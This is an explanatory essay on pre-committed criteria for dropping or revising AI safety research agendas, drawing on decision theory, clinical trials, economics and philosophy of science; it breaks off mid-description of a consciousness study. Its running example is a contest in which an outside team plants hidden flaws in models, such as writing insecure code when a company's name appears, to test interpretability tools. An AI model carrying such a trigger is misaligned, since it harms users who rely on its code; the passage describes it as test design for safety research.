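# Pre-committed criteria for dropping or revising an AI safety agenda

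## What is a pre-committed criterion for dropping an agenda?

An abandonment criterion, or kill criterion, is a condition for stopping a piece of work that people agree on before the results are in. A poker player can set one for an evening's play, and a company can set one for a product. In AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence, a criterion can apply to a whole agenda. An agenda is a sustained line of research or policy work based on a shared bet about what will reduce that risk.

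Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a technical agenda, study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what the network computes. They bet that this will expose dangerous flaws that don't show in its behaviour. Supporters of compute governance, a policy agenda, want governments to track or limit the specialised chips used to train advanced AI. They bet that chips are easier to control than software or ideas. Either bet could be wrong, and years could pass before anyone involved admitted it.

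Researchers mostly decide whether to drop an agenda by research taste, meaning skill at judging which questions and approaches will prove fruitful. But the people who know an agenda best have usually put the most into it. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. In *Quit* (2022), a popular book on decision-making, former professional poker player Annie Duke argues that people expect to heed the signs of failure but then explain them away, so they should write down in advance which signs would make them quit. People still disagree about whether such criteria help those who set them learn, or whether they mostly rewrite the criteria once following them would mean quitting.

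### The six parts of a complete criterion

A criterion that other people can hold its authors to has six parts:

- an observable, something that people can measure or check;
- a threshold, the value of the observable that separates going on from stopping;
- a date by which the work must reach the threshold;
- a judge, who decides whether it did;
- a consequence, which fixes what stops and how soon;
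- a procedure for changing the criterion itself.

In the First Round Review interview *Grit or Quit?*, Duke recommends "states and dates" and gives a template: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." The "state" combines an observable with a threshold.

The template's closing words name a consequence, which may be enough for one person. Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* reports Duke's example of a player who must leave the table after losing $2,000. The same person tracks the losses, applies the rule and leaves. In a research group, different people have these roles. The staff who interpret the result may depend on it for their jobs, and "quit" could mean anything from closing the team to renaming it. Duke recommends that founders regularly review their benchmarks with an outside "quitting coach". A coach can only advise, so an agenda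 with many people and a budget also needs a judge whose decision is binding.

### Four families, by what happens if nobody acts

Advance commitments differ most in their default, that is, in what follows when the moment comes and everyone sits still.

Under a sunset clause, a law, rule or agency ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep it must act. The clause requires only a date, not an observable result. Legislatures may renew without reviewing how well the law, rule or agency has worked, and how often they do so is an empirical question.

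A kill criterion makes stopping the default and ties it to evidence, but it doesn't stop a project by itself. Salaries and computing bills continue until somebody ends them, whereas an expired law has no force even if every official forgets about it. A funder can make stopping more automatic by writing the criterion into the grant, so that the next payment goes out only if the project has passed its threshold.

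A revision trigger requires someone to reconsider the plan when a condition arises, but leaves the outcome open. Duke allows for this in the First Round Review interview, where she separates "automatic kills" from signals that call for more information before a decision. The trigger can also be a date. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), a management guide based on Duke's book, recommends that leaders set fixed intervals for rerunning the cost-benefit analysis of a goal. The legal counterpart is a review clause, which requires an evaluation of a law by a set date but lets the law continue whatever the evaluators find.

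To preregister a study, researchers deposit a dated plan, with hypotheses and analyses, before they see the data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (2020) lists three features: a design and analysis plan fixed beforehand, a public copy posted before the outcomes are known, and a report of all the planned analyses. Researchers who depart from the plan can still publish, and the only check is that readers can compare the plan with the published report. Audits suggest that such departures are common. *Lessons learned*, an account of one brain-imaging centre's move to open science, explains that for a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the work starts and, if it accepts the plan, guarantees publication once the work is complete. This gives researchers less to gain from a flattering result.

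### Sharpening a vague criterion

Suppose an interpretability group announces that it will stop "if interpretability does not pan out." Nobody could hold the group to that, because "pan out" has no fixed meaning. A member could cite a striking paper about the inner workings of a model as success, while a critic could reply that the agenda has failed because no developer relies on such work to catch dangerous systems.

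An observable settles what would count as success. For example, the group could choose a contest in which an outside team trains eighty models and plants a different flaw in each, such as a habit of writing insecure code whenever a certain company's name comes up. The team gives forty of the models, picked at random, to investigators with interpretability tools, and the other forty to equally experienced investigators who can only question the models. The observable is the difference between the numbers of flaws the two sides find. The comparison is necessary because if both sides find thirty flaws, the tools have added nothing.

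The group then has to settle how large a lead is enough. If the side with the tools wins by three, supporters will see progress, but sceptics will put it down to luck. So the group sets the threshold at a lead of eight.

Without a deadline, the interpretability group could still answer any bad result with "not yet". A deadline, say 31 December 2028, rules that out. It is easy to drift when the deadline is far off, so Duke's advice to founders is useful here too. When a founder says new sales will take six months to close, she suggests that the adviser ask what should be visible after one month. The interpretability group could likewise hold a small trial run at the end of 2027.

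People would also dispute the scoring. If an investigator reports that a model "writes poor code for some clients" without naming the company that triggers this, the two sides will disagree about whether the report counts as a find. The group therefore appoints three outside scientists, employed by neither the group nor its funder, to score the reports without knowing which side wrote them.

The group also defines "stop" in writing. If the lead falls short, the group will start no new interpretability projects and will move its staff and computing budget to other work within six months. It therefore cannot trim the budget by a tenth and claim to have kept its word.

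Finally, the contest may become outdated before it takes place, and the group will want to change the terms. Psychologists already have a routine for this, described in *Update your preregistration*, guidance for users of the research archive PsychArchives. Researchers who have not yet had access to their data submit a new version of the preregistration with a new timestamp, and the old one stays on record. They list any later deviations separately and include the list with the manuscript. The interpretability group could adopt the same routine, allow updates only until the day the outside team hands over the models, and require the judges' consent to every change.

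A criterion with all six parts can still lead to the wrong decision. A false stop means dropping an agenda that would have succeeded, and a false continuation means keeping one that will not. Suppose plain questioning finds 40 per cent of the flaws. If the tools add nothing, the side using them will still lead by eight or more by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If the tools raise the rate to 70 per cent, for an average lead of twelve, that side will lead by less than eight about 14 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold makes false continuations rarer but false stops more common. Testing more models reduces both errors. No amount of testing can show whether planted flaws are a fair stand-in for flaws that arise on their own, and the agenda's value may depend on whether they are.

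### Telling goalpost-moving from legitimate revision

Goalpost-moving is changing a stated criterion because it is about to apply, rather than because of independent reasons to think it wrong. A ban on all changes would prevent this, but it would also prevent justified changes. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, a paper on clinical trials, describes the Physicians' Health Study of aspirin. Its monitoring committee recommended ending the trial because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths, the prespecified primary outcome. By then, the data showed that aspirin helped prevent heart attacks, but the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve it for that use because heart attacks were not the primary outcome.

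So some changes should go through, and the difficulty is that the definition of goalpost-moving turns on motive, which outsiders cannot see. Four questions of fact can stand in for it:

- When did the change come, relative to the trigger?
- Would the reason for it have held had the result gone the other way?
- Did the authors disclose it?
- Who approved it?

People who set a criterion before seeing any results cannot tailor it to them. For Evans, the main consideration in changing a trial's plan is whether the decision is independent of the trial's own data. Even informal impressions can compromise that independence, such as those a doctor forms by watching certain patients improve. Evidence from outside the trial is a safer basis for a change. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, quotes an eczema study whose researchers had planned to detect a change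 of 3 points on a symptom scale. New evidence suggested that slightly smaller changes were also real, so they lowered the figure to 2.5 and raised their recruitment target from 200 people to 303.

The question about the opposite result is the most probing of the four. In *The Error-Reversal Heuristic*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) proposes a similar question for authors who admit a mistake but insist that their conclusions stand. An environmental group had said that exposure to a toxin was 80 per cent of the legal limit. The correct figure was 8 per cent, but the group kept its recommendations. Gelman asks how it would have reacted to an error in the other direction, and assumes that it would have called a tenfold increase a big deal. A reader of the post objects that some advice rightly survives a large correction, since Russian roulette is a bad idea whether the risk is one in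 six or one in thirty. The objection is sound, but it is weaker when the authors set a threshold beforehand, because anyone can then check whether both figures fall on the same side of it.

Another reader, who plans statistical tests with marketers, asks the question before the data arrive. Marketers often want to keep spending when a result is positive but too weak to be statistically significant. The reader asks what they would do if the result were equally weak but negative. They would still keep spending, reasoning that the result doesn't prove harm.

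The interpretability group might face the same question. Suppose its trial run goes badly and it then proposes to count near misses as finds. If it would not have proposed this after a good run, it is loosening the criterion to avoid failing. But if another laboratory shows that planted flaws are far easier to find than natural ones, the group has a reason to make the contest harder, regardless of how the trial run went. More generally, Lakens argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that departing from the plan can make a test more severe as well as less.

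Disclosing a change lets other people ask these questions. Willroth and Atherton (2024) asked editors of psychology journals how departures from preregistered plans affected their view of a manuscript, on a scale from 1 (greatly harmed) to 5 (greatly improved). Departures that researchers reported and explained averaged 3.3, while those that came to light only in peer review averaged 1.3. Only 34 of the 170 editors approached took part, but the gap is wide. A disclosed change can still be a bad one, so approval matters too. Evans considers who makes the decision more important than where the new information came from or whether anyone has reviewed interim data. The decision should be made by people who don't know the results, which may rule out the sponsor, the investigators and a monitoring committee that has seen interim figures.

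Real cases usually meet some conditions and fail others. The ISCHEMIA trial assigned 5,179 patients with stable heart disease either to routine invasive treatment or to medication first. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* (Correia and Rassi, 2018) recounts that the trial's registry entry changed in January 2018, eleven months before the expected end. The primary outcome had been cardiovascular death or a non-fatal heart attack, and the change added resuscitated cardiac arrest and hospital admission for unstable angina or heart failure. The 2012 protocol had allowed an independent panel to extend the follow-up or change the outcome if events across both groups combined were rarer than expected. But the full protocol appeared on the public registry only in February 2018, after the change.

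The trial does well on approval but poorly on timing and disclosure. Opinion is divided on whether the reason for the change would have held if the result had been the opposite. A low total number of events does not show which group is doing better, so the reason would seem to hold either way. Correia and Rassi reply that the total still allows a reasonable prediction of the main result. They add that hospital admission depends on a doctor's judgement, and that doctors might more readily admit a patient they knew had not had the procedure, which would favour invasive treatment. On balance this looks like a legitimate revision that the trialists disclosed badly. Publishing the 2012 rule in 2012 would have prevented most of the suspicion. The invasive strategy also did no better on the original measures. *Effects of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention on Death and Myocardial Infarction*, a later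 meta-analysis, reports that the two groups did not differ in deaths or heart attacks.

### Frontier safety policies

The best-known advance commitments in AI come from the companies that build it. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules linking the capabilities of its most advanced models to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such rules if-then commitments. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would produce something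 similar. Most of these rules have an observable and a consequence but no date, since an event triggers them. Karnofsky found the early thresholds vague, with wording such as "meaningfully improved assistance" that left much room for interpretation once models began to pass the easy tests. He suggested pairing each threshold with the hardest practical test, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Under a voluntary policy, the developer also normally judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can amend the policy. It may add an escape clause, which lets it set the commitment aside in named circumstances, such as when a rival presses ahead without comparable safeguards.

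## When does binding yourself in advance pay?

An escape clause restores some of the freedom that a commitment removes, but it is not obvious why anyone should give up that freedom at all. A group that has promised to stop after a missed milestone has to stop, whereas without the promise it could stop or continue, whichever looked better by then. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, this objection weakened the case for binding central banks to rules until 1977, because a bank with a free hand could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would require.

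### The case for commitment

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that binding yourself in advance can help because people act now on what they expect the authorities to do later. Suppose a government would prefer no houses on a flood plain, but would build dams and levees to protect any that were there. If people knew that the government would leave the houses unprotected, they would live elsewhere. Because they know it will protect them, they build on the flood plain, and the government then builds the dams and levees. Protecting the houses is the best choice once they exist, but the country ends up with houses in the wrong place and has to pay for flood control.

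Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best today but will no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's model, the best policy for the second period takes into account how people respond in the first period to the policy they expect. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose ignores that response because it has already happened. Waiting does no harm only if people don't respond in advance or their response doesn't matter.

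Their main example is inflation. Unemployment in their model is u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected and λ is a positive constant. Policymakers can push unemployment below u* by creating more inflation than people expect. But people know policymakers are tempted to do this and come to expect the higher inflation, so xᵉ catches up with x and unemployment returns to u* while inflation stays high. If policymakers had no power to create inflation, unemployment would be the same and prices would be stable.

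A funder of AI safety research can be in the same position. It would rather not support weak agendas, but once a team has hired staff and built tools, a bridging grant may look better than letting the team disperse. Researchers who expect the grant have less reason to choose their agenda carefully or to report trouble early. A stopping rule that they believe will be applied changes what they propose. Credibility matters to other outsiders too. Kydland and Prescott suspected that investors were holding back from investing in new sources of oil because they expected future price controls, whatever the government intended at the time. Likewise, a rival may match an AI developer's promise to halt at a capability threshold only if it believes the promise.

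Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate the rules and that these take effect only after two years. If a research group put a similar delay on changes to its criterion, it could still revise the criterion for later milestones, but not for the one it is about to miss.

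Time inconsistency arises even among people who reason perfectly. Research groups also have to interpret their own results, and they usually hope for a particular answer. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they build it by searching their memories selectively without noticing. Building such a case is easier when a result is ambiguous than when the group must judge it against a numerical criterion.

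Timing also matters. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements were less biased, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. This suggests that a criterion agreed after the results are in comes too late to change how people read them, though applying the finding to research agendas is an inference, because Tetlock tested accountability rather than stopping rules.

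In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster describes four ways people bind themselves: they remove options, make them harder to take, delay them, or keep themselves from knowing about them. A research group can use all four. A grant that ends automatically removes an option, and a rule that outside judges must approve any change makes changing harder. A waiting period delays changes, and a group that cannot see interim results knows less about which changes would suit it.

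Elster also had second thoughts about how often people bind themselves. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, he recalls a criticism from the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that political actors never want to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. The same suspicion is useful when judging an abandonment criterion, because a funder may write one for its grantees, or a laboratory's leaders for their successors, and whoever writes it then loses little if the rule turns out to be a bad one.

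### The case for flexibility

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses knows more after hearing the song than he did when he gave the first order, and normally the better-informed person should prevail. The crew are right to ignore him only because the song distorts his judgement more than it informs it. Results also both inform researchers and distort their judgement, because after a milestone researchers know more and have more to lose.

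Economists have modelled the balance between commitment and discretion. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) models a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public doesn't, but is tempted to create surprise inflation. The best arrangement is a cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose below it. The stronger the temptation is relative to the value of the bank's private information, the less freedom the bank should have, and in the extreme case it should have none. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies savers who expect both to learn about their own needs and to face temptation, and finds that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two of that paper's results and shows that the best plan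 can also include "money-burning", a deliberate waste of resources. For a research agenda, the nearest equivalent of these limits is a minimum standard below which the group must stop, with room for judgement above it.

A floor still has to be in the right place, and nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for the contract to cover them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it. The plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal.

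Milestones have the same weakness. The interpretability group that agreed to find eight more planted flaws than its rivals could pass by tuning its tools to the kinds of flaw outside teams like to plant, without getting any better at finding flaws that arise on their own. Adding clauses helps only against the tricks somebody has thought of. For Hart, the important question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide what it leaves out, which he calls the residual control right. In an abandonment criterion, that right belongs to the judge and to whoever can approve changes, so those two parts of the criterion matter most when something unexpected happens. Karnofsky has argued along similar lines against rigid commitments by AI companies.

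People can also keep following a rule after it stops being useful because they are afraid to break it. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory (*Willpower and Personal Rules*, 2004), people judge their own willpower by what they have done before, so one lapse makes the next more likely. That gives people a reason to keep a rule even when nobody else enforces it, but it can also lead them to adopt rules that are too rigid. A group might stop a promising agenda mainly to prove that it keeps its word.

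A funder can calculate the value of flexibility. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin asked around 1980 whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal, and objected to treating this as one all-or-nothing decision. In their two-stage example, with illustrative figures, the first stage costs 2, the second costs 8, and the finished project should return 9 on average, so a funder who commits to both stages expects to lose 1. But suppose the first stage will show whether the return is likely to be 14 or 4, with equal chances. The funder can pay 2, stop if the likely return is 4, and otherwise pay 8 more for an expected 14. The average gain is then ½ × (14 − 8) − 2 = 1.

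The difference is option value, the value of being able to decide after learning something. It depends on how much the first stage reveals. If the news could move the estimate only to 11 or 7, the same strategy would lose 0.5 on average. It also depends on the funder stopping when the news is bad. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) point out that an investment is flexible because it can be abandoned, not simply because it is split into small payments. A company that prices a project as if it could abandon it, and then never does, has overpaid. The argument for keeping options open therefore depends on someone being willing to close a project, and a rule is one way to make sure that happens.

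### A worked example

Suppose an agenda has a 0.30 chance of being productive. Its next stage uses 1 unit of resources and returns 5 units if the agenda is productive, and nothing otherwise. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.20, the break-even point, since 5 × 0.20 = 1. A group that always continues can expect a net return of 5 × 0.30 − 1 = 0.50 units.

Before paying for the stage, the group checks whether the agenda has met a milestone. Productive agendas meet it with probability 0.7 and unproductive ones with probability 0.2. Out of 100 such agendas, 30 are productive, and 21 of those pass. Of the 70 unproductive ones, 14 pass. So 21 of the 35 that pass are productive, and a pass raises the chance that the agenda is productive from 0.30 to 0.60. Only 9 of the 65 that miss are productive, so a miss lowers the chance to 0.14. That is below break-even, so the group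 should stop if the agenda misses the milestone.

Under the rule "stop if missed", the 100 agendas cost 35 and return 21 × 5 = 105. The profit is 70, or 0.70 per agenda, compared with 0.50 for always continuing.

The improvement of 0.20 per agenda is the net effect of two kinds of error. Per 100 agendas, the rule makes 9 false stops, each of which gives up a return of 5 to save a cost of 1, for a total loss of 36. It also prevents 56 false continuations, which would have lost 1 each, so the net gain is 20. Because a false stop here loses four times as much as a false continuation, the group should tolerate many failures before it quits. Clinical trialists make a similar trade-off with formal stopping boundaries.

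The rule helps only groups that would otherwise have carried on after a miss, since a group that reasoned perfectly would stop anyway. If a group without the rule would stop after a random half of its misses, the rule is worth only an extra 0.10. Even that figure assumes the group obeys its own rule, an assumption psychologists have tested in experiments.

Now suppose the judge is lenient and turns half of all misses into passes. Productive agendas then pass 85 per cent of the time and unproductive ones 60 per cent, so an agenda that passes has only a 0.38 chance of being productive. The rule is worth 0.60 and keeps half its benefit.

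If the judge stays strict but the milestone is a poor one, which productive agendas meet with probability only 0.4, a miss leaves a 0.24 chance that the agenda is productive. That is above break-even, so the group should continue, but the rule makes it stop. The rule is then worth 0.34, less than having no rule.

| Case | Productive agendas that pass | Unproductive agendas that pass | Chance of being productive after a pass | Chance after a miss | Value of "stop if missed" |
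|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good milestone, strict judge | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Good milestone, lenient judge | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Poor milestone, strict judge | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Always continuing is worth 0.50 in every row. With the lenient judge, a good rule loses part of its benefit but is still better than always continuing, because stopping the agendas that still fail is as justified as before. The poor milestone makes the rule worse than always continuing, because it stops too many agendas that should have continued.

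However demanding a milestone sounds, missing it justifies stopping only if productive agendas miss it sufficiently less often than unproductive ones. In the example, the odds that the agenda is productive are 30 to 70 before the milestone. A miss multiplies those odds by the miss rate of productive agendas divided by the miss rate of unproductive ones. Stopping is right only if the resulting odds are below the break-even odds of 20 to 80, which requires a ratio below about 0.58. The good milestone has a ratio of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, whether the judge is strict or lenient. The poor one has a ratio of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so missing it doesn't justify stopping.

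### Why young agendas may need revision triggers

Early milestones are likely to be poor at separating good agendas from bad ones. A young agenda has crude methods and few people, so it may miss its targets even if the underlying idea is good. Adner and Levinthal describe an "impossibility of proving failure". If engineers miss a technical target, the company learns only that they could not reach it with that time and budget, not that more time or a different approach would also have failed. Early work also turns up possibilities nobody foresaw when setting the target, and a rigid criterion can prevent people from pursuing them.

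Managers at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but that kept getting reprieves. People inside a project fear stopping it by mistake, while executives with many projects to fund must also worry about mistakenly continuing projects that tie up money. Strict deadlines and narrow goals make stopping easier, but they also cause companies to miss discoveries. Adner and Levinthal therefore think the options approach suits a foreign factory or a technology licence better than a new technology with many possible uses, though they don't conclude that companies should let projects run.

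McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied that such narrow limits were inconsistent with options theory. In a rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal argued that discovering new projects along the way differs from choosing among follow-on projects known at the start. Most young AI safety agendas are closer to discovery, since researchers are still working out what a useful result would look like.

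Sometimes no milestone could have captured the reason to quit. According to VoxEU, Hart turned away from his theory of residual control rights in nearly all his recent work because the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a theoretical argument against it.

A revision trigger suits these conditions better than a hard stop. With the poor milestone, a miss would lead to a review, assumed here to find fresh evidence as informative as the good milestone. If the group continues only when that evidence is favourable, the policy is worth 0.73 before the cost of the review, compared with 0.50 for always continuing and 0.34 for the hard stop. It therefore beats always continuing if each review costs less than about 0.31. If the reviewers approve every agenda, the policy is worth 0.50 minus the cost of reviewing, which is still better than the hard stop unless reviews are expensive. With the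 good milestone, approving every agenda would eliminate the whole benefit of stopping.

When a revision trigger is met, the people who reconsider the plan may be the ones who want it to continue. Venture capital contracts can address this problem by transferring control to investors. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) studied 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts often tied voting and board rights to performance, so that investors took full control if the company did badly and founders kept or gained control if it did well. Hart gives the example of a contract that passes control to the investor when earnings fall below a set level. The decision whether to close the company then belongs to someone who wouldn't lose a job or a vision they cherish if it closed.

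A funder could do the same by moving the decision from the research team to an outside panel when the team misses a milestone. Kaplan and Strömberg describe what the contracts contain but do not measure whether they improve results. Venture capitalists also share in a company's profits, which gives them a reason to judge well. A panel reviewing a safety agenda would have no such stake and no profit figure to go by.

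The trigger can become stricter over time. Under Weitzman and colleagues' main assumptions, the government should have kept funding coal-based fuel as long as its estimated cost exceeded that of imported oil by less than $11 a barrel. That margin shrinks to zero as the government spends the subsidy, because less remains to be learned. A young agenda could start with a review after its first missed milestone and accept a hard stop later, once it has a milestone that good agendas usually meet and bad ones usually miss.

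## Can a research programme say in advance what would defeat it?

A hard stop makes sense only if a missed milestone counts against the agenda rather than the equipment, the staff or the test. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to tell which of these is at fault. Their examples come mostly from physics and chemistry, but anyone who writes an abandonment criterion faces the same difficulty.

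### Popper's demand

In Vienna in 1919, Karl Popper noticed that followers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler found confirmation of their theories wherever they looked. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) illustrates this with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save it. A Freudian could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, while an Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either school would fail to explain, and he came to see this as a weakness.

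Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by a definite amount. British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in May 1919. Popper argued that finding no bending would have refuted the theory.

Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it rules something out. Writing about psychoanalysis, he added that people should agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory, and he asked whether analysts had ever discussed such criteria. He complained that Marxists had made testable predictions about the coming revolution, then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence when the predictions failed. He thought this rescued the theory only by making it unscientific.

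### Blaming the assumptions

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the main obstacle in 1906. Nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, because deriving a prediction from it requires further assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other laws of nature. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation O, and O fails to appear, then at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough other beliefs. Philosophers call the combined argument the Duhem–Quine thesis.

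The orbits of Uranus and Mercury show why it is hard to say in advance what would defeat a theory. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the orbit that astronomers calculated from Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where such a planet would be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. A rule to drop Newton's laws if a planet left its calculated orbit would have been wrong for Uranus but right for Mercury.

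An interpretability group that lost its contest over planted flaws could blame many of its assumptions. It could argue that its investigators needed more training, that the models were too small, or that planted flaws are unlike natural ones, and any of these might be true. The group can limit its excuses by checking some assumptions before the contest, such as whether its investigators can find a flaw whose location they already know. It can also write down which explanations it will not use if it loses. But it cannot list every assumption, for the same reason that Hart's power plant could not list every impurity in the coal.

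### Lakatos and the missing deadline

Imre Lakatos summed up Popper's recipe as boldness in conjectures and austerity in refutations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's own account as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. Lakatos set out that account most fully in his paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970).

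Lakatos judged research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core of claims that its researchers have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion and gravity belonged to the hard core, and the number of planets belonged to the belt.

Researchers may adjust the belt, but some adjustments are better than others. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new, unexpected predictions and some of these come true, as the proposal of Neptune did. It is degenerating if its changes only accommodate known failures. The proposal of Vulcan falls in between, since Le Verrier made a new prediction but nobody confirmed it. Outsiders can use this distinction to test an excuse. If the interpretability group blames small models, it should predict what its tools will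 find in larger ones, and somebody should then check that prediction.

Lakatos denied that criteria set in advance could give an immediate verdict on a research programme, a hope he called "instant rationality". In 1815 the physician William Prout suggested that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at about 35.5, and for most of a century the idea seemed refuted. Early in the twentieth century they learned that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Because a programme can do badly for decades and then recover, Lakatos thought that people could judge it reliably only in hindsight, and that young programmes should be treated leniently.

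His friend, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, pointed out the weakness in Lakatos's standard in an essay for the same volume. Without a time limit, the standard never gives anyone a reason to drop a programme, because one that has done badly for a decade may still recover. But a time limit revives the argument that Lakatos had used against Popper. If it was reasonable to wait this long, why not wait a little longer? Feyerabend concluded that the standard was either empty or open to Lakatos's own objections, which fit his doubt that science has any fixed method.

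Lakatos replied in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), conceding that researchers could rationally take the risk of staying with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, provided they admitted its poor record and did not deceive themselves about the risk. He added that journal editors should refuse to publish such researchers' papers and research foundations should refuse to fund them.

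A foundation can, without contradiction, refuse to pay for work that is rational to do, because it only needs a better use for the money, not proof that the programme is false. In the worked example of the 100 agendas, an agenda that missed its milestone still had a 0.14 chance of being productive, which is far from a refutation. But the next stage would cost 1 unit and return about 0.7 on average. Logic can't answer Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer, but comparing the expected return with other uses of the money often can. A deadline therefore records a judgement about what the resources could do elsewhere, and whoever sets it should defend it on those grounds.

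### Accepting an idea and working on it

The American philosopher Larry Laudan drew a related distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. He held that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but may pursue a different one if it is currently solving problems faster than its rivals. Galileo's physics and John Dalton's atomic chemistry both started with fewer successes than the established views but were advancing quickly enough to deserve attention.

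So one result can have different consequences for a developer and a funder. An AI developer that wants to use interpretability tools to decide whether a model is safe to release has to accept that the tools work, while a funder considering another year of research only has to think them worth pursuing. If the tools lose the contest over planted flaws, the developer should not rely on them, but the funder may reasonably continue to fund the research. An abandonment criterion should state which decision it governs.

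Laudan's test for pursuit is hard to apply to a young programme, because its rate of progress is hard to measure. A group that solved one problem last year and two this year has doubled its rate, but that may mean nothing. Supporters can also inflate the count by choosing easy problems.

### Two theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with rival theories design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. This addresses Duhem's problem directly, because each side approves the instruments, sample and analysis before knowing which theory the results will favour, and so finds it harder to blame them later for an unfavourable result.

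The Cogitate Consortium organised one of the largest adversarial collaborations, to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is the capacity of a network to influence itself as a whole, and the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the broadcast.

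*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Leading proponents of both theories signed it, including Stanislas Dehaene for GNWT and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi for IIT. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

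Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had the blood flow in their brains tracked by a scanner (fMRI), 102 had their brains' magnetic fields measured by sensors (MEG), and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All of them saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds and were turned left, right or forwards. They had to spot two particular images in each block, so most of what they saw required no response. For fMRI and MEG, the teams used a third of the data to settle the analysis methods and tested the predictions on the rest.

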